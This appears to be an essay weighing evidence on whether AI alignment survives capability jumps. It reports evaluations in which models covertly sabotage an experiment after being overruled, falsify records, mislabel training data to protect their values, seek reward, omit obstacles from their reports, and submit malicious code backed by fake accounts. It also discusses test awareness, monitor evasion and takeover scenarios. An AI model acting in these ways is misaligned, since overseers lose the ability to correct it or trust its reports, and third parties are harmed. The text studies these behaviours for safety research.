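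Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The risk update attributes the behaviour to something Claude models learned in pretraining that later training failed to suppress. The fix took several months to develop and used training data very unlike the test. Soares would expect developers to be able to remove a fault they could see, so the improvement alone is not evidence against his view. But the way it was achieved slightly favours the continuity view, because the models had to apply what they learned to a different kind of situation.

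In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new failures. An AI auditor played out each scenario 20 times with every model, and GPT-5.5 classified the results. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment over AI welfare concerns, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs between them, though all ten sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

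A second scenario tests for too much obedience, which is almost the opposite problem. The founder of a failing start-up asks an agent on his laptop to help close it, and the agent finds signs that he has paid himself $35,000 improperly. The researchers counted how often models altered company records in a way that could hide the evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 in 17 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Four successive versions of Claude Opus had the following results in the two scenarios.

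| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Interfered secretly | Altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

All four versions avoided secret sabotage, but the other rates went up and down. With so few runs, some of this variation is probably chance. A result of 5 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 47 percent, so Opus 4.8 may be no worse than Opus 4.7. The fall from 13 to 2 is too large to dismiss as chance. Lynch and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank models, partly because they developed the scenarios by trying them on a few models, including Opus 4.5.

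Neither view predicts this pattern well. If good behaviour tended to fail as models became more capable, the later versions should have done worse, and on the whole they didn't. But if propensities changed only by small steps, interference shouldn't have dropped from 65 to 10 percent from one version to the next. A change in training can evidently alter a model's behaviour a lot in a single release. This change was an improvement, but the continuity view doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

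The researchers' third experiment bears on whether a model will protect its own values. They asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's orders, for example to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers wrote in the prompt that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave in the same way, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When they attached this consequence to the opposite label instead, the rate fell to 16.7 percent, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same.

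Under the first prompt, the rate of wrong labels was 62 percent for Opus 4.6, 83 percent for Opus 4.7 and 74 percent for Opus 4.8, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.5. The gap between companies may mean little, because the researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 percent, largely because it usually declined to give either label, which Anthropic permits. Some models still gave the wrong label when given an explicit option to abstain.

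This behaviour is a modest form of the goal protection that Ruthenis predicts. Mythos Preview defended roughly the values its developers had tried to teach it, which is a reason to think that trained values can persist in more capable models. But it defended them by corrupting information that its developers would use to correct its successors, and a model with bad values could do the same. The result therefore supports distinguishing trained goals from trained deference and giving the goals a higher *t*.

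UK AISI has looked for sabotage of safety research in a longer series of Claude models. It found none in Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. More recently, it reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously, and that both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. This is the steadiest record of good behaviour in any of the comparisons, but both sides of the debate would have predicted it, because a model that was scheming patiently would also behave well for now.

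### Reward-seeking and candour in OpenAI's models

Successive commercial models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoids much of this problem by comparing versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader wanted.

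The failing here was *reward-seeking*, or trying to satisfy whatever assigns the score. This differs from power-seeking, though a system that pursued its score strongly enough might seek control over the grader. The direction of the change fits Soares's argument that training on results improves competence without moving goals towards what developers intended. It fits less well with Millidge's argument, which suggests that a model's understanding of what people want would help to keep it acting in their interests.

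Barak and Christiano can point out that researchers detected the tendency partway through training, in a system that was nowhere near able to take over. Had the researchers tested only the last version, they would have seen the tendency but not its growth. The experiment shows how reinforcement learning changed this model in the absence of safety training, so it doesn't show how well the usual safety training would have held up.

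OpenAI's comparison of two finished models gave more mixed results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

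The continuity view predicts similar scores from one model to the next when the upgrade is modest, and Soares has no reason to expect anything else before the turn. The omissions are a failure of candour rather than an attempt to gain power. They could still matter a great deal for carry-over, because people who rely on a model's account of its own work may overlook its other failings. Redwood's complaint about misleading output on hard tasks concerned earlier models from a different company, so this problem, at least, doesn't seem to be disappearing as capability grows.

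### The Mythos 5 incident

The most serious recent failure occurred during a test. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. The institute had been giving AI agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left the agents connected to the internet with some safety filters off, as was its practice then. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

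Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those runs, out of the 43 it took part in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, compared with one run in 79 for all the other models combined. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes a count of individual actions, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by another model. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

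Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to complete its task, not to gain lasting power. Its failing closely resembles one that Anthropic described in April, when it warned that Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to get past an obstacle. The description of Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model so far would have been a poor basis for predicting its successor's conduct, and the list of its known faults a better one. The incident therefore gives some support to the continuity view, though the trait that carried over was a bad one. The April figures count completions and the July figures count whole runs, so they can't show whether the tendency had grown.

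Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including one in January that involved an early version of an older model, Opus 4.6. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake, which makes their behaviour more excusable than that of Mythos 5. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

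In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it attacked just as often when the researchers told it that a target was a real person with no connection to the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

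This counts somewhat against Millidge's argument that values should generalize well because judging is easier than doing. Mythos 5 could judge the action correctly, but it often didn't act on that judgement, as Soares would expect. On the other hand, the conflict between judgement and action was visible in a model that couldn't take over, and developers now have a specific fault to study. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

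Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the developers corrected a dangerous tendency within a few months, as proponents of the continuity view believe they can. If awareness explains it, the newer models may be as willing to attack as Mythos 5 was, and Soares would regard their better scores as the false reassurance he predicted.

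### How recognising a test can look like better behaviour

Greater awareness of being tested could produce such a result by itself. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and never attacks in those it does. If it recognises 10 percent of runs as tests, researchers will observe attacks in 18 percent of all runs. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 70 percent of runs as tests, they will observe attacks in 6 percent. The observed rate will have fallen by two thirds, even though the two models would behave identically in a situation that neither took for a test.

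Researchers can try to correct for this by looking only at runs in which the model gave no sign of recognising the test. In the example, both models would then have a rate of 20 percent. The correction works less well if a model recognises tests without mentioning it, or if the runs it recognises as tests also differ from the others in other ways. For example, an unusually tempting opportunity to attack might both look artificial and make the model more likely to attack.

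Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues found that, in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, far more often than models from other companies did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, but they don't support the idea that awareness made it behave better. Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated may even have made an attack seem more acceptable.

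For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Carlsmith might object that people are again applying a double standard if they then dismiss good behaviour because the model knew about the test. The two cases differ somewhat, because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real and kept attacking after the researchers said they were, so its belief is a poor excuse. Discounting good behaviour requires evidence that the model would act worse if it didn't recognise the test.

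Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview behaved better because it was aware of being evaluated. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the network related to that awareness and repeated the tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. If the method works as intended, awareness was making the model look somewhat better than it was, but wasn't hiding a large tendency to seek power. Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misbehaviour that depends on a situation seeming real.

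The company relies more on records of employees' everyday work with the model, which don't have this problem because the work is real. But ordinary work contains fewer strange or extreme situations than a test can. Mythos Preview's recklessness came to light in everyday work, so this method can find faults that evaluations miss. The records could not show how the model would act if it had a realistic chance to seize power, because no such chance came up.

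It is also becoming harder to rule out that models recognise when they are being tested. Souly and colleagues had found that models performed near chance at telling one set of test transcripts from real deployment. In its later work on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so. A model that can do this when prompted may not do it otherwise, so the finding concerns capability more than propensity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous model and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Astra's alignment scores were roughly unchanged, but for these reasons they are slightly weaker evidence of good propensities than its predecessor's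 were.

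## Which observations short of the threshold would favour each view

Good behaviour from successive models fits both views, because Soares expects alignment to look fine until the turn. An observation favours one side only if the other side thought it less likely beforehand. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that observations of present systems could refute.

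In the company's essay, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask for a theory with evidence behind it, not a real unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They object to a theory that makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, but later said their view had always been compatible with both.

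The essay compares suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is less helpful than it looks because people trust the cookies after meeting many co-workers, almost none of whom were poisoners, and nobody has experience with an AI that could take over the world.

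"Unfalsifiable" can mean that a claim fits anything that could happen, or that it makes a definite prediction nobody can check yet. Before the telescope, the claim that Jupiter had moons was unfalsifiable in the second sense, but it was true. Soares's prediction is also unfalsifiable only in the second sense, since a superintelligence that stayed friendly would refute it. Being hard to check doesn't make the prediction false, but it does make near-certainty hard to justify.

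Yudkowsky usually answers that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. A doctor can be almost certain that a patient with symptoms of rabies will die without knowing on which day, but that confidence comes from thousands of earlier patients. Yudkowsky and Soares have no earlier cases of this kind, so confidence in their theory has to come from other predictions that turn out to be correct.

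Duncan Sabien, who defends the book, argues that current systems are bearing out MIRI's core predictions about emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (targets that poorly represent what people want). These are successes if MIRI made the predictions clearly enough beforehand. But a prediction that some models will sometimes deceive people doesn't specify how often, and many people who expect AI to turn out well would have agreed with it.

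The theory doesn't predict that people will catch many AI systems plotting to kill everyone, because a system too weak to succeed would have little reason to plot, and a capable one would have reason to hide its plans. Mechanize therefore makes a mistake in the other direction when its essay presents the fact that few, if any, have been caught as a failure of the theory's most natural prediction.

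### What would move Soares

In a 2022 essay, Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count some evidence against his view, chiefly models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He wanted to be able to refer back to the essay when people later told him to change his mind. Having said this, he could hardly have claimed strong support for his view if models had turned out to be terrible at moral questions.

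Soares thinks most of the evidence that could have warned people has already arrived, so those who weren't persuaded by 2022 will probably stay unpersuaded until it is too late. He admits that this is inconvenient, though Mechanize would call it a convenient excuse. The claim does seem to follow from his view rather than from a wish to avoid refutation, but it gives outsiders no reason to agree with him.

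One of two things that might change Soares's mind is a technical understanding of intelligence, though he doesn't say what it would have to contain. A good candidate would be a theory that predicted a network's eventual goal from its training data. If researchers used it to make correct forecasts for hundreds of small networks, they could check whether goals are the "free parameter" that Soares describes. Other pessimists have asked for similar things, such as a mathematical bound on how badly a learning agent could do, which would still hold if the agent built a successor.

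The other observation would be AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. Soares can't say which thresholds, but writes that he hopes he will know them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but by then it would be too late to affect what anyone should work on.

His essay does contain one demanding test, which Yudkowsky devised. An AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability, making strawberries instead of something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards shows that it is corrigible or very well aligned. But a system that could build a strawberry cell by cell might already be able to take over. Researchers could try weaker versions, such as giving an agent a large budget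 and a hard task, then checking whether it stops and returns the remaining money when it finishes.

### Is autonomous mathematics such a threshold?

In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, which is the best candidate so far for a feat far outside training. There is a good case for counting it, because the answer to an open problem can't be in the training data, so a system that finds it has gone beyond what people showed it. Soares's example of such a feat was the moon landing, and a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over a century seems comparable.

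On most measures, the newest models don't treat people markedly worse than their predecessors did, which is evidence that reasoning at this level doesn't destroy trained good behaviour. The evidence is weaker than it might be because outsiders may not have tested the conduct of the models that found the proofs.

Soares could reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward correct ones during training, and progress has been slower on work without such checks. Even proving a new theorem is a familiar kind of task. His essay also places the turn in "domains that allow for significant reshaping of the world", whereas proving a theorem gives a system no power over anyone and no new reason to avoid shutdown. A system with strange goals would therefore do the mathematics as readily as one with good goals.

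Byrnes's loop of open-ended discovery includes choosing the problems and building on the results, so a model that solves a problem its developers chose has also performed only part of the loop.

The mathematics therefore counts against a strong version of Soares's view, on which a system capable of original reasoning would already have lost its alignment. It counts much less against the version in which alignment fails once a system can use its reasoning to change the world. A better test would be original work in a field where developers hadn't trained the system and no program could check the answers. An agent that ran a biology laboratory for several months would be one example. If it still behaved well when it could have gained by cheating, Soares ought to become noticeably less confident in his view, and he could say now whether he would.

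Committing too much to a single threshold is also a mistake. One forum user promised to put their estimate of the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent if AI wrote non-trivial papers in mathematics and physics and people were still alive six months later. For this autumn's proofs, the six months end in May, and survival until then would rule out only the fastest disasters.

### Barak's question and two replies

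In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI systems would change his critics' expectations, including Yudkowsky's. One participant who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism offered two possibilities.

The participant would like to see failure rates close to zero on alignment tests that are within the model's abilities. Models would almost never refuse a proper request, grant an improper one, delete a whole codebase, lie in their written reasoning or contribute to a user's psychosis. Companies say they will keep such problems under control, so the participant wants them to show they can do so in today's easier cases before asking anyone to trust them with harder ones.

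Mythos 5's attacks on real people and GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions about its own work show that this condition is far from met in late 2026. Redwood Research's essay on current models also argues that their ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially on work that people find hard to check. On such work, a failure rate near zero might only mean that the graders missed the failures.

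Another participant warned that a campaign to drive failures to zero could mislead the researchers running it, because every fall in the failure rate would feel like progress. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects the observed rate to reach zero even if alignment is failing, as models become more aware of their situation and companies train against the misbehaviour they catch.

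The problem can arise even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* considers training on human feedback. If people systematically overlook some kind of mistake, the training favours it over mistakes they would notice. The problems that remain are then the ones people miss, so a later catastrophic error is more likely to come without warning.

A near-zero failure rate would be much more convincing if researchers had kept some tests from the people who trained the model and had run the tests many times. If a model behaves well in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

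The participant's alternative was "full human interpretability of GPT-2 Small", a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. People would have to understand everything the network does and how. This would be a first complete success for a method that people might eventually use to identify an AI system's goals, and a step towards the technical understanding that Soares wants. It wouldn't show that any later system had good goals, because GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards and can't plan a takeover.

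The participant said that even success would probably not change their overall view, although it would considerably change their expectations and make the world seem saner. This need not be stubbornness, since someone who lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 95 to 85 percent would have cut the odds from 19 to 1 to less than 6 to 1, and would still want companies to stop.

### Barak's own commitment

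Barak expects that if AI is on a path to catastrophe, there will be failures of growing size along the way. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view if AI systems crossed some threshold and started to behave in a completely strategic way, or if a new method gave developers arbitrary levels of intelligence without more computing power.

Neither has happened, though there has been some movement towards both. Models recognise tests more often than before. But Mythos 5 caused unusual traffic that staff noticed, which a system trying to hide its aims would have reason to avoid. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

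In the book, a fictional AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after such a run. When a critic pointed out that methods can work on small models and fail on large ones, Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale, but he had meant that Sable's run was a minor addition to an already trained system. Companies can test his prediction by assessing a model before and after it works on a hard problem for a day with far more computing power than usual.

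The prediction of growing failures is harder to test, because Barak doesn't specify the interval between them. Suppose the worst AI accident in one year costs $1 million. If that cost grows tenfold each year, it reaches $1 trillion after six years, but if it grows a thousandfold, it takes only two. Both paths fit what Barak wrote, but the second would give people almost no time to learn from the accidents.

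Daniel Kokotajlo, who doubts that near-takeovers will precede a successful takeover, asked Barak which failures he expected to come before the first unrecoverable one and resemble it closely enough for researchers to learn how to prevent it. The request is fair, because most failures reported so far, such as flattery and cheating on coding tests, could become much more harmful without resembling an attempt to seize power. A better example would be an agent that copied itself to an outside server and stayed hidden there for a week, or one that tampered with the training of its successor.

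Kokotajlo also expects models to keep improving in *apparent* alignment. Tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so the kinds they miss could get worse while the scores improve. Another participant asked gradualists to predict, rather than promise, the least worrying event that would make companies pause. An answer would help, because Barak acknowledges that people might see many failures and explain them all away.

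Mechanize's charge also applies to Barak's side. The clearest refutation of his claim would be an unforeseen AI takeover that left nobody alive to record it. A long series of small accidents would support him whether or not it ended in disaster. If there were no serious accidents, he could say that alignment was going well, but Greenblatt could say that scheming AIs were waiting to act.

### Candidate observations

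The observations in the table would help separate the two sides, and all of them could come before any system is able to take over. The second column includes predictions that follow from the before-and-after argument.

| Observation | On Soares and Yudkowsky's view | On the continuity view | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on ordinary alignment tests improve | Likely, until the turn | Likely, if developers work at it | Hardly at all |
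| An alignment method survives a change of training paradigm | Less likely, especially if the new systems learn a lot outside training | Likely, with some adjustment | Moderately |
| Propensities follow a curve that someone forecast | Possible, until the turn | Likely | Weakly if the forecast succeeds, better if it fails |
| Capability jumps and alignment holds | Unlikely, if the jump is in general reasoning | Likely, once the jump has happened | Strongly |
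| Capability jumps and alignment breaks | Likely | Unlikely | Strongly |
| Mid-level systems try to gain power and fail | Few cases, because capable systems wait | Several cases of growing size, if alignment is failing | Moderately, but an absence of cases means little |
| Researchers can read a system's goals, and the goals are good and stay stable as it improves | Unlikely | Likely | Strongly, if the readings are reliable |

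The training paradigm has already changed once on a large scale, when companies began training models to reason at length. Many of the older alignment methods remained in use, which slightly favours continuity, but companies changed those methods at the same time, which makes the evidence less clear. For a fair test, developers would have to choose a method, predict in writing how well it would work under the new kind of training, and leave it unchanged until they had the results.

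A forecast also has to say what would cause the trouble. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a useful example, from a presentation in early 2024 about *inner misalignment*, in which a system acquires goals other than those its training was supposed to instil. The presentation gave three reasons why this might become a big problem:

- enough scaling of pretraining could produce misalignment by itself (a 5 to 10 percent chance of being catastrophic);
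- reinforcement learning on top of pretraining could inadvertently select a misaligned persona (10 to 15 percent);
- large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, with rewards for results, could select misaligned agents.

The essay concludes that researchers have encountered inner misalignment, but not yet the reasons to expect it to be hard to solve. Each reason names a kind of training, so researchers can increase that kind and see whether the predicted fault appears, which is a more precise test than a general forecast of misalignment would allow. If a company made its agents' training tasks ten times longer and power-seeking didn't rise, that would count against the last reason but not the other two.

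A failed forecast of propensity would be stronger evidence than a successful one. If sabotage rates follow the predicted curve for five generations, Soares can still say that the turn hasn't come yet. A wide departure from the curve would weaken the case for relying on smooth change, even if models sabotaged less than predicted. Nobody had published a forecast that the sharp fall in interference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could confirm or refute.

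An abrupt gain in capability across many fields would be the most direct test of whether alignment fails in the way Soares describes. A sudden gain in chess alone would not test his claim. If a model suddenly learned to do original research in fields as different as law and chemistry, and its behaviour held up, Soares would have to explain why this wasn't the transition he meant. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model behaved well only because it had become better at recognising tests.

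Failed bids for power would confirm that AI systems want power, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but also that some reveal this too early to succeed, which gives people warning. Mechanize points out that a system can be far from helpless and still be unable to take over. Microsoft, for example, would be difficult to shut down but couldn't overthrow humanity. An AI system with comparable influence would have plenty to gain from modest misconduct, so its behaviour would be more informative than that of a model in a sandbox, though it would also be much more dangerous to study.

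Reading a system's goals directly would avoid many of these difficulties, because it wouldn't depend on what the system chose to do. Researchers would first need to check the readings, for example by having one team train networks to have particular hidden goals and another try to identify those goals without being told anything about them. If the second team were right in 95 cases out of 100, people could take its reading of a commercial model seriously. Soares would still ask whether the method would work on a mind with unfamiliar concepts. Researchers could partly answer him by repeating the test on networks that had learned in a very different way.

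### An illustrative update

Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely and, to use invented numbers, gives an alignment method a 0.7 probability of surviving the next change of training paradigm if the continuity view is right and 0.2 if Soares is right. If the method survives, the odds in favour of continuity rise from even to 3.5 to 1 (0.7/0.2), a probability of 78 percent. If it fails, they fall to 3 to 8 (0.3/0.8), a probability of 27 percent.

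Carlsmith has pointed out that someone who reasons well shouldn't be able to predict which way their opinion will move. If people already expect GPT-5 to be impressive, for example, they shouldn't also expect to become much more worried when it arrives. The numbers above are consistent with this. The method has a 45 percent chance of surviving, and 45 percent of 78 plus 55 percent of 27 is about 50, where the person started.

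If Soares would become more confident in the sharp left turn on seeing alignment break at some level of capability, he has to become less confident when a system passes that level without a break. How much less depends on how likely he thought the break was. If he gave it only a 5 percent chance, its absence should hardly change his confidence.

People will disagree about the two probabilities too. Soares might give the method a 0.6 chance of surviving if his view is right, because he expects most methods to work until the turn. The odds would then move only to about 1.2 to 1. Writing the probabilities down beforehand wouldn't remove that disagreement, but it would stop people from choosing them after seeing the result.

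Five successes at 3.5 to 1 each would give combined odds of 525 to 1 only if the results were independent under each view. They aren't independent here, because the main doubt about every one of them is that methods may work below the threshold and stop working above it.

Suppose that on the continuity view one underlying fact decides all the tests, so a run of successes is as probable as a single success, at 0.7. On Soares's view, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every method works until the threshold, and that otherwise each method independently has a one in nine chance of passing its test. The probability of a single success is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.2, but the probability of a run of successes falls towards 0.1 as the run gets longer. A single success therefore favours the continuity view by 3.5 to 1, and a long run favours it by nearly 7 to 1.

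| Successes in a row | Odds for continuity if results are independent | Odds if they share the same doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 525 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 276,000 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

Successes after the second add almost no evidence. The odds can't go above 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1, however many tests the methods pass. To raise the odds further, researchers need an observation that would be surprising even if methods always worked up to the threshold. A sixth upgrade with the same assessment wouldn't be surprising in that case, but reliable readings of a system's goals might be.

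Repeated bad results can also share a cause. Ten models from one company might cheat because they were trained on the same flawed set of tasks, in which case they would provide little more evidence than one model.

### Estimating the carry-over probability

Suppose good behaviour has survived 19 of 20 upgrades from one model to the next. A standard estimate of the chance that it survives the next upgrade adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 20/22, or 91 percent. This estimate may not apply to the carry-over probability *t*, because *t* concerns the step across the threshold, which may differ in kind from the earlier upgrades.

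Let *r* be the probability that crossing the threshold resembles past upgrades in the ways that matter. If it does, carry-over has a 91 percent chance. If it doesn't, suppose the chance is 30 percent. The overall probability of carry-over across the threshold is then *t* = 0.91*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*).

| Probability *r* that the threshold resembles past upgrades | *t* after 19 successes in 20 | *t* after an endless perfect record |
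|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

With *r* at 0.5 and a prior danger of 60 percent, the record of 20 upgrades reduces the danger to about 24 percent. An endless perfect record would reduce it only to 21 percent. With the same 20 upgrades, raising *r* to 0.9 would reduce it to 9 percent. Most of what anyone could still learn about *t* therefore depends on whether the threshold resembles earlier transitions.

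People can only count transitions that they survived, so the record also has a bias that more counting can't remove. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Barak objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a world. But climbers on that ladder would also have found every rung safe so far. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one of the first 100 rungs is explosive, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Ten safe rungs would lower that probability only to about 47 percent.

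When a new model misbehaves in a surprising way, its developers could learn something about *r* by running the same test on the older models they have kept. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that some crucial phenomena wouldn't have shown up in weaker models however gradually AI advanced. Shlegeris thinks it matters whether people would have found them by looking harder. If the older models usually showed a milder form of the fault, weaker systems would deserve more trust as a guide to stronger ones. If they usually showed nothing, sceptics would have a good argument that weaker models won't show the next surprise either.

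They could also give more weight to transitions that share a feature with the threshold. Researchers gave models a new reason to break the rules by blocking the official route to a goal, and companies let models get further between corrections by introducing long reasoning. A transition from models that can't hide a side task from a monitor to models that usually can would be even closer to the threshold. If models still behaved well after each of these changes, that would be better evidence than good behaviour after twenty routine upgrades, though the changes together might cause damage that none of them caused alone.

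How much these observations can show depends on which threshold a person has in mind. General reasoning comes in degrees, and recent models have acquired some of it, so their record is relevant to the step that worries Soares. Their record is less relevant to the ability to take over, because no earlier transition has given a system a real chance to do so. Someone who wants a high *t* for that step has to know why the system behaves well. A new opportunity would change little if the system cares about people, but twenty good upgrades are weak evidence if it has behaved well because misconduct hasn't yet been worth the risk.
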